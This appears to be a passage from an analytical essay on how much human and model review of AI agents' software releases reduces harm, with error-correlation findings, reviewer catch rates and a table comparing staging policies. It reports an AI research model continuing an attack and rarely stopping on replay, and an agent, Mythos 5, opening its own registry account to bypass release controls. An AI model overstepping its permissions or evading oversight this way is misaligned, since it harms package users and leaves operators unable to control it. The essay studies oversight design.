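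Using another company's model may help less than the 0.40 figure suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), whether models agree too much depends on the definition of independence and on the models and questions compared. People also tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions. None of these experiments involved reviewing software releases, so the figures of 15% and 10% are only illustrations.

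Giving one agent many chances to reconsider may not help much either. Anthropic replayed its research model from the point where the model had recognised a real company and stopped its attack. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

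### When people approve without reading

The routine case assumed that a reviewer catches half of harmful releases, which may be far too high. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code on a coding task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The model that reviews commands in auto mode caught 89%.

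With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the two-hour hold prevents 16 harmful installs instead of 60, and the update's break-even benefit falls from 18 seconds per install to five. At 5%, the break-even benefit falls below two seconds, and the hold is hardly worthwhile. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

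The 89% figure doesn't show that a model can judge releases. The command to publish looks the same whether the release is good or faulty, so a reviewer has to look at the contents.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. An agent should therefore ask about a release once and show what has changed, which tests passed and how many people install the package. It should also ask before it starts. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through it.

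### How much the guesses matter

Nobody has measured p or h for honest releases by agents. If p is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected number of harmful installs in the routine case ranges from 12 to 1,190, and the break-even benefit ranges from two seconds to three minutes per install. For the new package, a 15-minute review becomes worthwhile once p exceeds about 1 in 240.

An operator can use the agent's record to set an upper limit on p. A common rule of thumb is that after n releases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. An operator would need about 3,000 such releases to support a p of 1 in 1,000. After 50, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so the earlier record would count for less.

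### Three policies compared

An operator could require a person to carry out every release. Suppose this takes 12 hours on average, because nobody may be available at first. The operator could instead have the agent stage every release by default, and a maintainer would decide within two hours, or within ten minutes if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. A policy based on reach would let the agent publish little-used packages directly and stage popular ones for two hours.

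The table gives the expected loss from each policy, measured in harmful installs. This includes break-ins, delays and the reviewer's time, with eight hours counted as one harmful install. The estimates assume that missing the routine update wastes one second per install, and that reviews catch half of harmful releases, or 30% if they last only ten minutes.

| Case | Publish at once | Never publish alone | Stage by default | Decide by reach |
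|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update to a popular package | 119 | 79 | 63 | 63 |
| New package with no users | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| Urgent fix to a popular package | 119 | 621 | 91 | 153 |

Staging by default does the least harm, or ties for the least, in both popular cases. The strictest policy does worst in the urgent case, where waiting 12 hours for a person leads to about 562 break-ins. Deciding by reach alone also does badly there, because download counts don't show whether an attack is under way. Adding the ten-minute exception to that policy would reduce the break-ins to 91.

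For the new package, staging adds only about 11 minutes per release compared with publishing directly. The larger problem is that many trivial requests could make reviewers careless about important ones. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful releases, the total for the routine update under staging would be about 106 minutes. Deciding by a release's reach would then do better, as long as having fewer requests kept reviewers attentive.

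The threshold for review should be fairly low. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the reviewer is careful, a 15-minute review is worthwhile once a bad release would reach about 63 installs before withdrawal. At LiteLLM's exposure time and unpinned share, that corresponds to a package with about 9,000 installs a week. If p is 1 in 100, it corresponds to about 900 installs a week.

A sensible policy would therefore stage releases of every package above that level, with only a short review when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The agent could publish smaller packages itself, up to a fixed number a day. It would need to check how widely a package is used before each release, since other projects may have started to depend on it. None of these policies would stop an agent that opens its own account, as Mythos 5 did. Preventing that requires blocking all of the agent's access to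 public registries.
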